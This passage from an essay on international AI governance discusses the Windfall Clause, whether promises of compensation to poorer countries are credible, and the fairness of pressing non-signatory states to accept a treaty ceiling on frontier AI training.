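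Companies could also promise a share of future profits, as Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in *The Windfall Clause* (2020). In their illustrative schedule, a company pays nothing on profits below 0.1 percent of world output, 1 percent on profits between 0.1 and 1 percent of output, and 20 percent on the next band. If world output is $100 trillion, a company with $50 billion in profits owes nothing and one with $1.5 trillion owes $109 billion. Because payments would begin only once a company made enormous profits, the clause offers nothing to a country that is waiting for medicines now.

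### Making the promise credible

Poorer countries have reason to doubt such promises. Rich countries pledged in 2009 to provide $100 billion a year in climate finance by 2020, but by the OECD's count they first reached that amount in 2022. COVAX, the international program for sharing COVID-19 vaccines, aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 but did not pass 1 billion until January 2022, after rich countries had bought much of the early supply.

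A promise is more believable if the leaders pay before the others give anything up. They could put several years' money into a fund at the start, or deliver chips to the recipients' own territory. A fixed formula, such as a small charge on every large training run, would also remove the need to seek donations each year. Recipients could hold half the seats on the fund's board, as they do in the ozone fund.

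The bigger difficulty is that the countries with the strongest claims have the least to bargain with. A possible host can demand payment for turning developers away, but Malawi can't because no developers are trying to go there. Some poor countries sell minerals that the industry needs, and Prashad thinks they should be more than suppliers of copper and lithium, but a country that stopped selling would hurt itself before it hurt the industry. If leaders pay only for what others could withhold, most of the money will go to rich hosts such as the Gulf states. A fund meant to compensate for delay should therefore pay according to need and loss. The leaders can deal with hosts separately, mostly by controlling where chips go.

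### Pressing other countries to sign

The treaty Finke imagines would begin with China and the NATO members, which together have about 30% of the world's people. India, Japan, Brazil and the Gulf states would be outside it at first. Finke expects the signatories to press other states to join, because the danger threatens all of humanity, and thinks every state able to host frontier development would probably sign. The pressure would therefore fall much more on countries that build or host frontier AI than on those that only use AI.

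Some of it would be fair. A country that shelters an unrestrained developer endangers people in Malawi and Bolivia as much as people in the treaty's member states. It can't justify this by saying it never agreed to the treaty, because the duty not to impose such a danger on others doesn't depend on agreement. And if the signatories did nothing, each month of their own restraint would make sheltering the developer more profitable.

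But pressing a country to respect the ceiling is different from pressing it to accept everything else in the treaty. The signatories would have chosen the ceiling, the inspectors and the rules for changing both. They would also keep training up to the ceiling, and Finke's withdrawal clause would give them time to stay ahead of an outsider that was catching up. A country like India could reasonably offer to respect the ceiling and admit inspectors but refuse to sign until it had a vote. The signatories would have little reason to punish it, since it would already be doing what is needed for safety.

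The kind of pressure matters too. Refusing to ship chips for a large data center that inspectors can't enter does little more than stop a country from building something dangerous there. Cutting off loans, or the ordinary AI services that doctors and farmers use, would hurt people who have no influence over any data center. Some limits would need hardly any pressure. At the Security Council in September, Amodei proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, as Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports.

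Finke doesn't specify what kind of pressure the signatories would use, but expects that little besides concern for their reputations would keep the great powers in compliance with the treaty. If countries outside the treaty also faced trade penalties, a small country could suffer more for never joining than the United States or China would for violating it.
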